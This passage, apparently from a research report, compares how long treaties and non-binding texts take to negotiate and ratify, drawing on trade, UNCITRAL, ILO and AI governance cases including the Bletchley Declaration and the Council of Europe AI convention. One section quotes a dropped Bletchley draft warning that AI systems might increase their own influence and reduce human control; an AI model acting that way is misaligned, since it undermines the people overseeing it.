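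Ambition seems to explain some of the variation. Among democracies, trade talks tended to last longer when the new agreement went further than the partners' earlier ones. An agreement that raised their commitments on another tenth of its possible provisions took an estimated 279 days longer. Less democratic partners showed no such effect, perhaps because their leaders had less to fear from voters. Mölders (2015), in *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, also associated deeper provisions with longer negotiation and ratification. Declarations could therefore look faster merely because their commitments are less ambitious.

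An agreement's expected lifespan may also affect how long it takes to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2014), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested the idea behind Fearon's model, that governments hold out longer when a deal will last. In a random sample of agreements on different subjects, they compared those that had an expiry clause, or were expected to be short-lived for some other reason, with the rest. Agreements without an expiry clause took twice as long to negotiate.

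This is the closest thing to statistical evidence that provisional texts are quicker to negotiate, though treaties can have expiry clauses too. The result doesn't prove that adding an expiry clause to a given draft would halve the negotiating time. Governments choose whether to include one, and they may prefer short-lived agreements on subjects where they disagree less.

### From adoption to entry into force

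Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit group that works on intellectual property, compiled adoption and entry-into-force dates for 50 treaties. The median time between the two dates was 3.56 years for intellectual property treaties and 1.86 years for treaties on other subjects, such as outer space and tobacco. Intellectual property treaties took longer even though they required fewer ratifications, an average of eight compared with 22.

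Some of the dates in the table are wrong, and one error has a large effect. The table lists the Mine Ban Convention as entering into force on 1 March 2009, which makes it the slowest of the non-intellectual-property treaties at 11.45 years. It actually entered into force on 1 March 1999, less than a year and a half after its adoption. Correcting the date lowers the mean for these treaties from 3.42 to 2.89 years and the median from 1.86 to 1.81.

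Another error makes intellectual property treaties look faster than they were. The dates given for the Patent Cooperation Treaty, October 2001 and April 2002, are those of a later modification. States signed the treaty in June 1970, and it entered into force in January 1978. Correcting the dates raises the median for intellectual property treaties to about four years.

The corrected medians still come from a selection of well-known treaties, and individual treaties varied widely around them. The Convention on the Rights of the Child took effect in about nine months, while the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took more than ten and a half years.

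Governments that ratify after a treaty has taken effect wait longer than these figures suggest. In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, Korula (1992) examined 61 environmental treaties adopted after 1972 and calculated how long each of 31 European parties, including the European Community, took from a treaty's adoption until it was in force for that party. The average was 4.16 years, and the averages for individual parties ranged from three years to almost six and a half.

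Korula expected Western parliaments to cause longer delays than the communist governments of Eastern Europe, but found no statistically significant difference. One suggested explanation was that competing interests inside Eastern bureaucracies also caused delays. The Nordic countries were significantly faster than the rest of Europe, averaging 3.47 years compared with 4.30. Korula also cites an earlier sample of 33 environmental agreements of global interest, in which the average was 5.8 years.

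### What the averages leave out

All these averages are flawed because they cover only treaties that had taken effect. Korula left out the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states adopted in 1982 but which was still not in force ten years later. Korula's figure for each treaty also excludes governments that never joined it.

Suppose, for example, that ten treaties open for ratification at the same time. Six take effect after one year, two take effect after four years, and two are still not in force after ten. The average for the eight treaties in force is 1.75 years. Including the other two at ten years each raises the average to 3.4 years, and it will keep rising until they take effect. The median is one year in both cases, so it is the safer measure when only a few treaties are pending.

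The same thing happened with Knowledge Ecology International's figures. The group left the 2005 Convention on Choice of Court Agreements out of its averages because it was not yet in force. It took effect in October 2015, after more than ten years. The Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage is also missing from the averages, because the table gives only the year it took effect and not the month, which was April 2006. Adding both to the corrected figures raises the mean from 2.89 to 3.22 years and the median from 1.81 to 1.86.

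Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, avoided much of this bias by following treaties from signature. They studied more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties, which protect one country's investors in another. These need only two ratifications, but delays were still common. About half had both ratifications within two years of signature. At the end of 2005, about a quarter of signed investment treaties, more than 600, were not in force because one or both countries had not ratified them. Some of those were presumably recent. Others had little prospect of taking effect. Brazil, for example, signed fourteen in the mid- and late 1990s and ratified none.

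Haftel and Thompson used event history analysis, a family of methods that includes the Cox model. A treaty still unratified after six years counts as taking at least six years, so researchers don't have to discard it or guess when it will be ratified. The same approach could include negotiations that have not yet produced a text, if someone recorded when they began.

### What delays ratification

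Governments took longer to ratify the investment treaties when they faced greater legal hurdles at home, such as a vote in two chambers of parliament or a requirement for more than a simple majority. Wider political constraints on leaders also caused delay, but only under some conditions. Spilker and Koubi studied 220 environmental treaties and 162 countries between 1950 and 2000, and similarly found that countries were less likely to ratify if their constitutions required explicit approval by a legislative supermajority. A declaration should therefore save the most time for governments with demanding ratification procedures.

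Spilker and Koubi also found that states were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties. They counted a treaty as hard if it had features such as precise obligations, strong monitoring or enforcement, and procedures for settling disputes. Negotiators might therefore be able to speed up ratification by writing a vaguer treaty with no monitoring body.

More recent work on arms treaties makes that less convincing. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, looked separately at obligation, precision and delegation from 1976 to 2020. States were slower to join treaties with a high degree of obligation, but faster to join precise treaties and those that delegated more to third parties. States with active rivalries were also slower to join. Governments may find it easier to accept a disarmament treaty when they know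 exactly what it requires and someone will check that their rivals comply.

The finding on obligation fits the idea that legal force makes governments hesitate. But Onderco and Vignoli studied only treaties, so they compared stronger obligations with weaker ones, not binding texts with non-binding ones. Their result also covers only the time after adoption. A precise treaty with a monitoring body may take longer to negotiate but less time to ratify.

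A team at Uppsala University was more sceptical about the role of treaty design. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) used a database of 128 arms control agreements to study the gap between the number of states that sign an agreement and the number that ratify it. It found no statistically significant link between this gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, or whether an agreement was bilateral. Based on other research and individual cases, the team thought domestic politics was a more likely cause. The study came out of a two-day research event. It doesn't directly contradict Onderco and Vignoli, because it counted missing ratifications and did not measure how long ratification took.

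Mixing legal forms can also make the Uppsala data misleading. The non-binding 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme has a ratification gap of 100 per cent, the worst possible score, because its negotiators wanted to avoid a vote in the US Senate. A reader who took this score at face value would mistake the main procedural advantage of a non-binding text for a total failure.

### Why nobody has compared the two forms

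A few projects come close to comparing negotiating time by legal form. The American collection that Bradley and colleagues assembled is large enough, but it lacks negotiating times. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) compares two binding forms and finds that American treaties approved by the Senate last longer than congressional-executive agreements, which go through Congress by a politically easier route. It does not measure how long governments spend negotiating either form.

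Missing records are probably one reason for the gap. Researchers can sample treaties from the UN's register, but governments need not publish non-binding agreements. The start of a negotiation is even harder to date. A trade minister may announce that talks have opened, whereas officials may exchange drafts of a declaration for months before anyone mentions it in public. Counting from the opening of the summit would make almost any declaration look quick.

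The wide variation in negotiating times also makes small comparisons unreliable. Treaties in Moser and Rose's sample took 28 months on average. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times vary, is also 28 months for both treaties and declarations. If researchers compared ten of each, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 28 × √(2/10), or about 12.5 months. By the usual rule of two standard errors, only a difference of at least 25 months or so would be distinguishable from chance. A real saving of ten months would probably go unnoticed, and researchers could find a saving that doesn't exist because of which cases they happened to choose. With 88 of each, a difference of about eight and a half months would be enough.

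If governments choose declarations where they already agree, declarations will tend to look fast, and even a large sample would not remove this bias. The bias could also make declarations look slow, if governments turn to them after giving up on a treaty.

### Two texts from the same negotiators

Some international organisations produce both binding and non-binding texts, so the two can be compared under much the same procedure. UNCITRAL, the UN commission that drafts rules for international trade, writes both conventions, which are treaties, and model laws, which are non-binding texts for countries to copy into their own legislation. Its working groups normally decide by consensus and usually meet once or twice a year (Estrella Faria 2023). One secretariat prepares their documents in all six official UN languages. A comparison within UNCITRAL therefore holds constant the decision rule, the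 support staff and the burden of translation.

UNCITRAL's work on mediation comes unusually close to a natural experiment. In 2014 the United States proposed a convention to help companies enforce mediated settlements in foreign courts. Schnabel (2018), the American negotiator, recounts in *The Singapore Convention on Mediation* that governments disagreed from the start about the form. Some wanted a treaty, while others thought one premature because mediation was still new in many countries. The working group began drafting in September 2015 and settled the question only at its fourth session, in February 2017. As part of a compromise on five disputed points, it agreed to write a convention and a model law at the same time, which UNCITRAL had never done before.

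The group needed two more sessions, and the commission finalised both texts on 25 June 2018. Up to that point, the non-binding text was no faster. Alexander and Chong report in *An Introduction to the Singapore Convention on Mediation* that the commission adopted the model law that day but could only recommend the convention to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 20 December 2018, according to the Singapore Ministry of Law's *Singapore Convention on Mediation* (2019). The convention opened for signature in August 2019. It needed only three ratifications, as the legal publisher Conventus Law (2018) noted at the time, and it entered into force on 12 September 2020, more than two years after the model law was ready.

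Because the same delegates discussed the same subject in the same weeks, the pair controls for nearly everything that could distort a comparison of the two texts up to adoption. But this also makes it impossible to tell how long either text would have taken alone. The model law might have been ready earlier if nobody had wanted a treaty. It is equally possible that the sceptics accepted the convention because they could take the model law instead, in which case the non-binding text sped up the treaty.

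Two years also overstates how much sooner the model law could help a company. A government that chooses the model law does not have to wait for other governments to ratify, but it may still need a parliamentary vote, because a model law has no effect in a country until the legislature enacts it.

According to AALCO (2003), an intergovernmental legal organisation of Asian and African states, a working group drafted UNCITRAL's earlier model law on the same subject in three sessions. The later pair of texts took six. The earlier text was quicker at least partly because it omitted the hardest question, which was how courts should enforce settlements. Governments tried to agree on this, failed, and left it to national law, whereas enforcement was the whole purpose of the later project. The later six sessions also produced two texts instead of one. For both reasons, the comparison does not show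 that a model law alone takes half the time.

The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, allows a similar comparison. Its annual conference adopts conventions, which members can ratify, and recommendations, which are non-binding. Both need two thirds of the votes under Article 19 of the ILO's constitution. The conference normally discusses a proposed text of either kind at two successive sessions, though it can decide to use only one.

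The International Labour Conference discussed violence and harassment at work in 2018 and 2019, then adopted a convention and an accompanying recommendation on the same day in June 2019. The convention entered into force two years later. A recommendation on HIV and AIDS, with no convention attached, still took two sessions, in 2009 and 2010. Governments must also put recommendations, like conventions, before their national authorities, usually parliament, within a year or at most 18 months. A recommendation needs no ratification, but it doesn't bypass parliament as completely as a summit declaration can.

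The fixed calendar may hide a difference in effort. If delegates could finish a recommendation in five months and a convention in nine, both would still wait for the next annual conference. The number of sessions is therefore a poor measure of contracting costs. A better one would count meeting days, disputed clauses and the staff each government sent. The host of a summit sets the date and can choose whom to invite, so a declaration made outside a standing organisation could be much quicker than an ILO recommendation.

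## How quickly have states adopted and acted on declarations about AI?

Governments have adopted at least six prominent non-binding texts on AI since 2019. Each took between about three months and two years, counting from the first public mandate or announcement. No treaty has the same content and participants as any of these texts, so the cases can't show how much time the non-binding form saved. They do show what the time was spent on and how soon governments acted afterwards.

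| Text | Starting point | Adopted | Time taken | Support | First operational result | First revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI | May 2018: committee agrees to form an expert group | 22 May 2019 | 12 months | 47 adherents, including the EU, by May 2024 | February 2020: online policy observatory | 8 November 2023 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2019: General Conference asks for a text | November 2021 | 24 months | 193 member states | 2023: readiness assessment for governments | None |
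| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | May 2023: leaders launch the process | 30 October 2023 | 5 months | 7 countries and the EU | February 2025: reporting system for companies | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | 7 June 2023: UK announces a summit | 1 November 2023 | 5 months | 28 countries and the EU | May 2024: second summit and interim scientific report | None |
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 | About December 2023: talks begin | 21 March 2024 | 3 months | No objection from the 193 UN members | None of its own | None |
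| New Delhi Declaration | February 2025: India confirmed as next host | 19 February 2026 | 12 months | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Voluntary platforms presented at the summit | None |

Here, an operational result is the first thing that governments, or an organisation working for them, set up or published to carry out the text. It counts even if it didn't change what any company or ministry does.

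### Why the starting date matters

Countries at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, issued the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The time it took depends on which of at least three reasonable starting dates is used. The UK government announced the summit on 7 June, 147 days before the declaration. On 4 September, 58 days before, it published five objectives and said that two representatives of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, were beginning discussions with other countries. The earliest draft with a known date is from 16 October, 16 days before the declaration.

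The June announcement is the closest equivalent to a treaty mandate because it set the host and the general subject. The match is imperfect because the government said then that countries and companies would agree on safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks, which is more than the declaration contained.

The same problem arises with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group. More than 50 experts took part, and the group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in the middle of March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. Adoption therefore came a year after the committee agreed to form the group, but less than ten weeks after it approved the draft.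 It would also be reasonable to count three years, because the OECD had been studying AI policy since 2016.

The New Delhi Declaration took either a year or five weeks, depending on the starting point chosen. India had a year's notice that it would host the 2026 summit. On 15 January, 35 days before the declaration, the EU gave formal notice that it meant to discuss a text (Council of the European Union, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions*, 2026).

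An early starting date is better for comparing declarations with treaties, because researchers usually time a treaty from its mandate or from the opening of talks. It may include months when officials did no work on the text, but a later date would leave out private consultations and preparatory drafts. Measured from the early date, even the summit declarations took months.

### Nine days to settle the Bletchley text

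The British hosts drafted the declaration and circulated it to the countries they had invited. Milligan and Deutsch reported for Bloomberg, in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023), that the draft of 16 October came with a timetable for officials to settle the final wording by 25 October. They kept to it, and the EU's member governments received the final version that day, according to the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023).

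Governments still changed a good deal in those nine days. The draft lines that Bloomberg published attributed potential harm to AI models' "most dangerous capabilities", while the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) attributes it to their "most significant capabilities". Governments also replaced a warning that AI systems might try to increase their own influence and reduce human control with a reference to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They changed the statement that AI "must" be safe to "should" and "clear" evaluation metrics to "appropriate" ones, but kept the word "catastrophic".

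The public record does not show who asked for each change. But nearly all the changes made the text milder, and a milder text is easier for 28 countries to accept in nine days.

The declaration leaves some important matters open. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some specialised systems. It gives no numerical threshold, and it is unclear whether "today" means November 2023 or the time of reading. The word "appropriate" appears nine times, usually to leave a decision to each government. The declaration sets no deadlines for national action, requires no reporting and creates no body to check what governments do. Its only dated commitment is to meet again in 2024.

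These gaps reflected disagreement among the participants. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and wrote about it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Some participants feared human extinction, some thought the dangers overblown, and others, including Martin, saw a series of separate and manageable security problems. Martin called the declaration "relatively thin on detail". TIME reported from the summit that officials did not try to agree on enforceable limits for the technology. UNCITRAL's first model law on mediation was also quick because its drafters left out the hardest question.

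Martin nevertheless thought the summit worthwhile, partly because bureaucracies need deadlines. Once leaders and journalists have arranged to attend a summit, the host can't postpone it over a disagreement about wording. Some of the speed may therefore have come from the fixed date, which governments could also set for a treaty conference.

The summit had several results in the following months, but few came from the declaration itself. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body for testing advanced models, around the time of the meeting, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). The announcements came so close to the declaration that they are very unlikely to have been a response to it, although the approaching summit may have sped them up. A smaller, mainly Western group of governments made a separate agreement with leading AI companies on testing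 models.

The hosts had also proposed a regular report on the state of AI safety science, written by experts from the participating countries. An interim version appeared in May 2024, just over six months after the summit. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024 without an amendment or ratification.

### Why UNESCO needed two years

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, took the longest. Its General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, normally meets every two years. In November 2019 the conference asked for a draft recommendation on the ethics of AI in time for its next session, in November 2021. This deadline largely determined how long the process took. Even if negotiators had finished in a year, the conference would normally not have voted on the text until a year later.

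UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) describes how the agency drafted its recommendation on AI ethics. The director-general appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020. They wrote a first version in six weeks, working online because of the pandemic, and revised it after a public consultation from June to August. The revised text, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is dated 7 September. Governments then had until the end of December to comment, and 48 member states did. UNESCO's staff worked the comments into a new draft in January and February.

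Governments did not start negotiating with one another until April 2021. Representatives of 102 member states attended the two formal sessions, both online. At the first, they got through only a very small part of the text in five days, even though the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had persuaded them to discuss only substantive amendments that mattered greatly to their countries.

The chair then organised informal consultations open to every member. Over three weeks, delegates met on 12 days for more than 40 hours and worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs, or about eight minutes per amendment. They could not take decisions in these consultations, so any state could reopen a point at the second formal session in June, and some did. The delegates finished on 25 June, five months before the General Conference.

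Governments negotiated on 22 days of the 24-month process. Expert work, public consultation, written comments and the conference schedule account for most of the rest. Much of that work was useful, and it may have shortened the negotiations by settling points in advance. But the two-year length reflects UNESCO's procedure for making recommendations far more than how hard its members bargained.

Choosing a UNESCO recommendation over a convention, which is a treaty, also saves governments little time before adoption. UNESCO prepares both under the same rules, which its *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021) cites. UNESCO's constitution, as reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1973), requires a simple majority for a recommendation and two thirds for a convention. The lower threshold probably saved little time in 2021, because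 the chair sought consensus on each paragraph. Governments must submit either kind of text to their competent national authorities within a year, but only a convention then needs ratification.

The non-binding form did affect delegates' arguments. Russia and Iran wanted a paragraph on open data to mention domestic legislation. A large majority refused, because the text was non-binding and everyone understood that each country's laws would still apply. In the last debate, about what the recommendation should expect of businesses and others, most delegates again opposed weaker language because nobody would be legally required to comply. This supports the idea that states need fewer escape clauses in a non-binding text.

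Russia sought an escape clause even in a recommendation, proposing to add "on a voluntary basis" to the preamble. Several delegations thought the phrase unnecessary in that kind of document, but they accepted it. Russia also had its reservations about other paragraphs recorded in the meeting's report.

Delegates sometimes bargained as if the wording might matter in other forums. Some objected to calling access to information a right because they wanted to keep to those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the meeting dropped the term. Others worried that readers might think ethical principles replaced human rights law. Singapore warned that a line about sharing code or datasets, which did not specify who should receive them, could harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Shaffer and Pollack had described how governments fight over non-binding rules that may resurface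 in another forum. A government that accepts a new "right" in a recommendation could well hear it quoted in a later treaty negotiation.

UNESCO's nearly universal membership does not by itself explain why its text took two years. The UN General Assembly has about as many members, yet it adopted resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, after roughly three months of talks. The United States wrote the draft and led the negotiations, without a panel of experts or a public consultation beforehand. The Assembly was also in session and did not have to wait for a biennial conference. UNESCO's text was far more detailed, with 11 policy areas and more than 140 numbered paragraphs in the draft.

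UNESCO's delegates cut most of the lists of organisations and documents from the text, because such lists are hard to complete and soon go out of date. The cuts removed three paragraphs from the preamble, saved time and made the text more durable.

### A new text for every summit

The host of each summit after Bletchley wrote a new text, on a different range of subjects and for a different group of countries, instead of revising the Bletchley Declaration. Participants in the summit series had to negotiate at least six texts in a little over two years, including the original declaration.

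EU records show these negotiations from one participant's side. The European Commission, the EU's executive, needs approval from the Council, where the member governments meet, to endorse a declaration for the EU. Under arrangements dating from 2017, the Commission tells the Council that it intends to negotiate a non-binding text and later asks for approval of the result.

| Summit | Earliest dated draft | Text submitted for EU approval | EU approval | Summit or declaration date |
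|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 16 October 2023 | 25 October | 30 October | 1 November |
| Seoul | 8 May 2024 | 13 May | Planned for 21 May | 21 May |
| Paris | 14 January 2025 | 4 February | 6 February | 10 February |
| New Delhi | 10 February 2026 (a revised version) | 12 February | By 20 February | 19 February |

The EU still went through internal approval, but this took only a few days to about a week each time.

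The haste weakened the member governments' control. They voted on the Bletchley text between 27 and 30 October, after the wording was final. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) shows that the same vote approved both the negotiations and the result, so the governments formally authorised the talks only after they had ended.

The organisers of the Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, wanted participants to sign three texts: a leaders' declaration, a ministers' statement and a statement of intent on safety science. The Commission learned of this only "at a late stage", according to the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), so it again combined the two steps. It showed drafts to the member states on 8 May and submitted final versions five days later.

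At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU joined the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU joined the ministers' statement. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but joined neither Seoul text.

For seven months before the Paris summit of February 2025, a working group of 29 states, along with international organisations, companies and civil society groups, met to look for common ground on AI governance. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describes this work. The summit's main statement was negotiated separately and in less time. The EU's governments authorised negotiations on 2 December 2024 and discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025).

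France had widened the agenda from safety to five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that a draft of 30 January barely mentioned the risks of AI, and an American signature already looked unlikely. The EU's vote on the final text opened on 5 February and ended the next day, even with two extensions. Italy voted in favour but reserved its position on one initiative, a platform for public-interest AI, for lack of detail, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

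The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) counts sixty others that did. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* reports that a British spokesperson cited concerns about national security and "global governance", and that a minister denied Britain was siding with Washington. US Vice President J. D. Vance had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

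More time might not have persuaded the two holdouts to sign. The Paris statement took longer to prepare than the Seoul texts, and doubts about an American signature were public in the week before the summit opened. France went ahead without two of the leading AI countries rather than keep bargaining or weaken the statement further.

A year later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China, Russia and Iran. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers. The wording helps explain the broad support. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and governments mostly "take note of" platforms, principles and guides that others had prepared. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear.

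Diplomats had finished almost all the drafting before the AI Impact Summit opened. The revised draft of 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is nearly identical to the published text, which differs mainly in corrections to grammar and spelling. The hosts continued to collect endorsements afterwards. The total rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported, and later reached 92.

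About three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration as the Bletchley one, but it did not extend the Bletchley commitments to the newcomers. Norway, for example, endorsed only the New Delhi text, so it never made the Bletchley commitment to work with others on the risks of frontier AI. Under a treaty, governments could have joined the original commitments later, and a revision would at least have started from them. Each declaration took little effort to make, but the participants had to negotiate a new one at each summit and did not end up with a single up-to-date text.

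### From adoption to action

The G7 code of conduct shows most clearly that quick adoption need not mean quick effect. Leaders of the group's seven large democracies launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. On 13 October, the European Commission opened a public survey on draft guidelines for developers of advanced AI, which G7 ministers had already approved for consultation, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on international AI guidelines to define EU position*. The leaders published the finished principles and code 17 days later, on 30 October.

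The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) summarised the code as a set of voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, covering every stage of a system's life. The G7 governments were therefore agreeing mainly on what to ask of companies and accepted few commitments of their own. This probably made the text easier to negotiate, but it also meant the code could have no effect until companies chose to follow it, and outsiders had no common way to check whether they did.

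The G7 wrote its AI code of conduct in a little over five months, but the system for reporting on it took another 15. The G7 asked the OECD to design that system, and the OECD ran a trial in the summer of 2024 before opening it in February 2025. The first reports from companies appeared that April.

Companies could have followed the code from the first day, and some may already have been doing what it asked. The reports can't establish when a company's practices began or whether the code changed them, because companies describe their own practices and choose whether to take part. The reports are still useful as evidence that a company has disclosed something in a common format.

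The time between adoption and follow-up varied for other texts. The OECD set up its policy observatory, an online collection of national AI policies and data, nine months after adopting its recommendation. UNESCO took until 2023 to publish its readiness assessment, which governments can use to check whether their laws and institutions are prepared for AI. Russia had objected to parts of this follow-up work during the negotiations, and delegates had answered that UNESCO would work only with "interested" states. UNESCO could therefore begin the assessment without every member's cooperation, but no state had to use it.

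The Seoul statement of intent led to a meeting fairly quickly, six months after the summit. Safety institutes and other government offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The group was small, several members already had staff working on the subject, and they only had to start cooperating, without accepting inspections or changing national law.

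General Assembly resolution 78/265 did not provide for an operational body. In August 2025, 17 months after adopting it, the Assembly set up an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but through a separate resolution and after further negotiations. Counting these as results of resolution 78/265 would overstate its effectiveness.

Non-binding texts are supposed to have their greatest advantage when they need revising, and the OECD's recommendation is the only one of the six that governments have formally revised. The committee approved a new definition of an AI system on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it 23 days later, on 8 November. No parliament had to ratify the change. Among other things, the new definition made clear that the recommendation covered generative AI, which produces content such as text and images.

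Governments took much longer to decide to act than to complete the formal steps. When they changed the text in 2023, nearly four and a half years had passed since adoption, and almost a year since the release of ChatGPT had made generative AI familiar to the public. A fuller revision followed on 3 May 2024, after a five-year review required by the original text. It added language on misinformation, misuse and the ability to override or shut down systems that behave harmfully. The next review is due within five years of the revision, and later ones at least every ten years. Governments can change the text sooner, but they are not required to review it more often.

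The non-binding OECD text probably had the clearest effect on law. The EU's AI Act, a binding regulation adopted in 2024, defines an AI system in terms very close to the OECD's revised definition, which came just in time for legislators to use. The definition gained legal force only through the EU's own legislative process, which had begun in 2021. The OECD also concluded in its 2024 review that governments were implementing the recommendation and using it as a reference for national policy. However, the OECD was assessing its own work, and the review does not show which policies governments would have adopted anyway.

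## How long has the first treaty on AI taken?

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, began preparing a treaty on AI in September 2019. By October 2026 the treaty had not entered into force. Its full title is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, and the Council of Europe describes it as the first binding international treaty in its field. It requires governments to keep uses of AI consistent with human rights, for example by assessing risks and giving people a way to complain about an AI system that affects them.

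| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 11 September 2019: mandate for a preparatory committee | April 2022: drafting committee first meets | 31 months |
| Drafting and negotiation | April 2022 | 14 March 2024: committee approves the draft | 23 months |
| Formal adoption | 14 March 2024 | 17 May 2024: ministers adopt the treaty | 2 months |
| Opening for signature | 17 May 2024 | 5 September 2024: ceremony in Vilnius | 4 months |
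| Ratification | 5 September 2024 | Unfinished on 23 October 2026 | 26 months so far |

The whole process had taken just over 85 months by that last date, and about a third of it came after adoption.

### Two and a half years of preparation

In May 2019 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, uses published documents to reconstruct what followed. The ministers' deputies approved the preparatory committee's mandate on 11 September (Council of Europe, 2020). The committee adopted its feasibility study in December 2020 at an online meeting of more than 200 people, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020).

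The organisation already used non-binding texts on the subject. Its ministers adopted a declaration on manipulative algorithms in February 2019. In April 2020, while the preparatory committee was at work, they adopted a recommendation on algorithms and human rights. According to the Council of Europe's report of the December meeting, the Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said that the study showed a need for rapid action but that soft law had inherent limitations. The organisation therefore turned towards a treaty even though it wanted to move quickly.

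Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* reports that one option in the study was to update existing treaties, such as those on cybercrime and data protection. Another was a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states much freedom in applying them. According to Stoyanova, the study favoured this over a more detailed convention because detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves to a framework, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The preparatory committee then spent another year on a paper about what the framework might contain, and adopted it in December 2021.

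A declaration would have needed some of this work too. The committee would not have had to compare types of treaty, but it would still have had to decide which risks to cover and consult people outside government. UNESCO's experts did similar groundwork for a non-binding text in about six months.

### What slowed the drafting

The first text, known as the Zero Draft, is dated 30 June 2022. Governments started negotiating in January 2023, according to *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), a statement by ECNL, a civil society group that attended as an observer. The EU did not have authority to negotiate until 21 November 2022. Other delegations may have been waiting for the EU, since all 27 of its member countries belong to the Council of Europe, but the dates alone don't prove that.

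The ministers wanted a finished draft by September 2023. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) for the April meeting records that the committee said it doubted it could meet this deadline. In June the committee agreed to hold informal sessions of its drafting group until December to look for solutions to the outstanding issues, according to the list for the next meeting. It was also working on a non-binding method for assessing AI risks, so the treaty did not have its full attention. The committee finished a second reading of the draft that December and approved it on 14 March 2024, about five and a half months late.

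Some wording was still unsettled after the second reading. The Council of Europe's published December draft contained several versions of a line in the preamble about privacy. One version referred to data protection rights only for countries that had joined the organisation's 1981 data protection convention, which the United States, among others, had not. A government about to accept legal duties has good reason to check that it isn't also endorsing a treaty it never signed.

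The treaty form created some extra work. The drafting group examined the final clauses in January 2023 (Council of Europe, 2023), and a declaration would have needed few of them. The committee also negotiated an explanatory report, an official commentary on each article. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2024) shows that delegates approved the treaty before they had settled all of the report's paragraphs, and finished the rest in writing. Non-binding agreements can have commentaries too, though, and the OECD wrote one for the revised definition in its recommendation.

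The negotiation looks shorter when measured in meeting days than in calendar months. Six of the committee's eight full meetings from January 2023 onwards took 21 days in all, so the eight together probably took just under 30. UNESCO's delegates negotiated on 22 days, but that count includes informal sessions and the committee's doesn't. Most of the 14 months between January 2023 and March 2024 fell between full meetings.

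Delegates bargained largely in private. In February 2023 the committee's chair, Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, complained about leaks of documents and of particular delegations' positions. He argued that governments must be able to take positions without being quoted publicly. The treaty negotiators therefore had much of the privacy that Lipson associated with informal agreements.

### How far the duties reach companies

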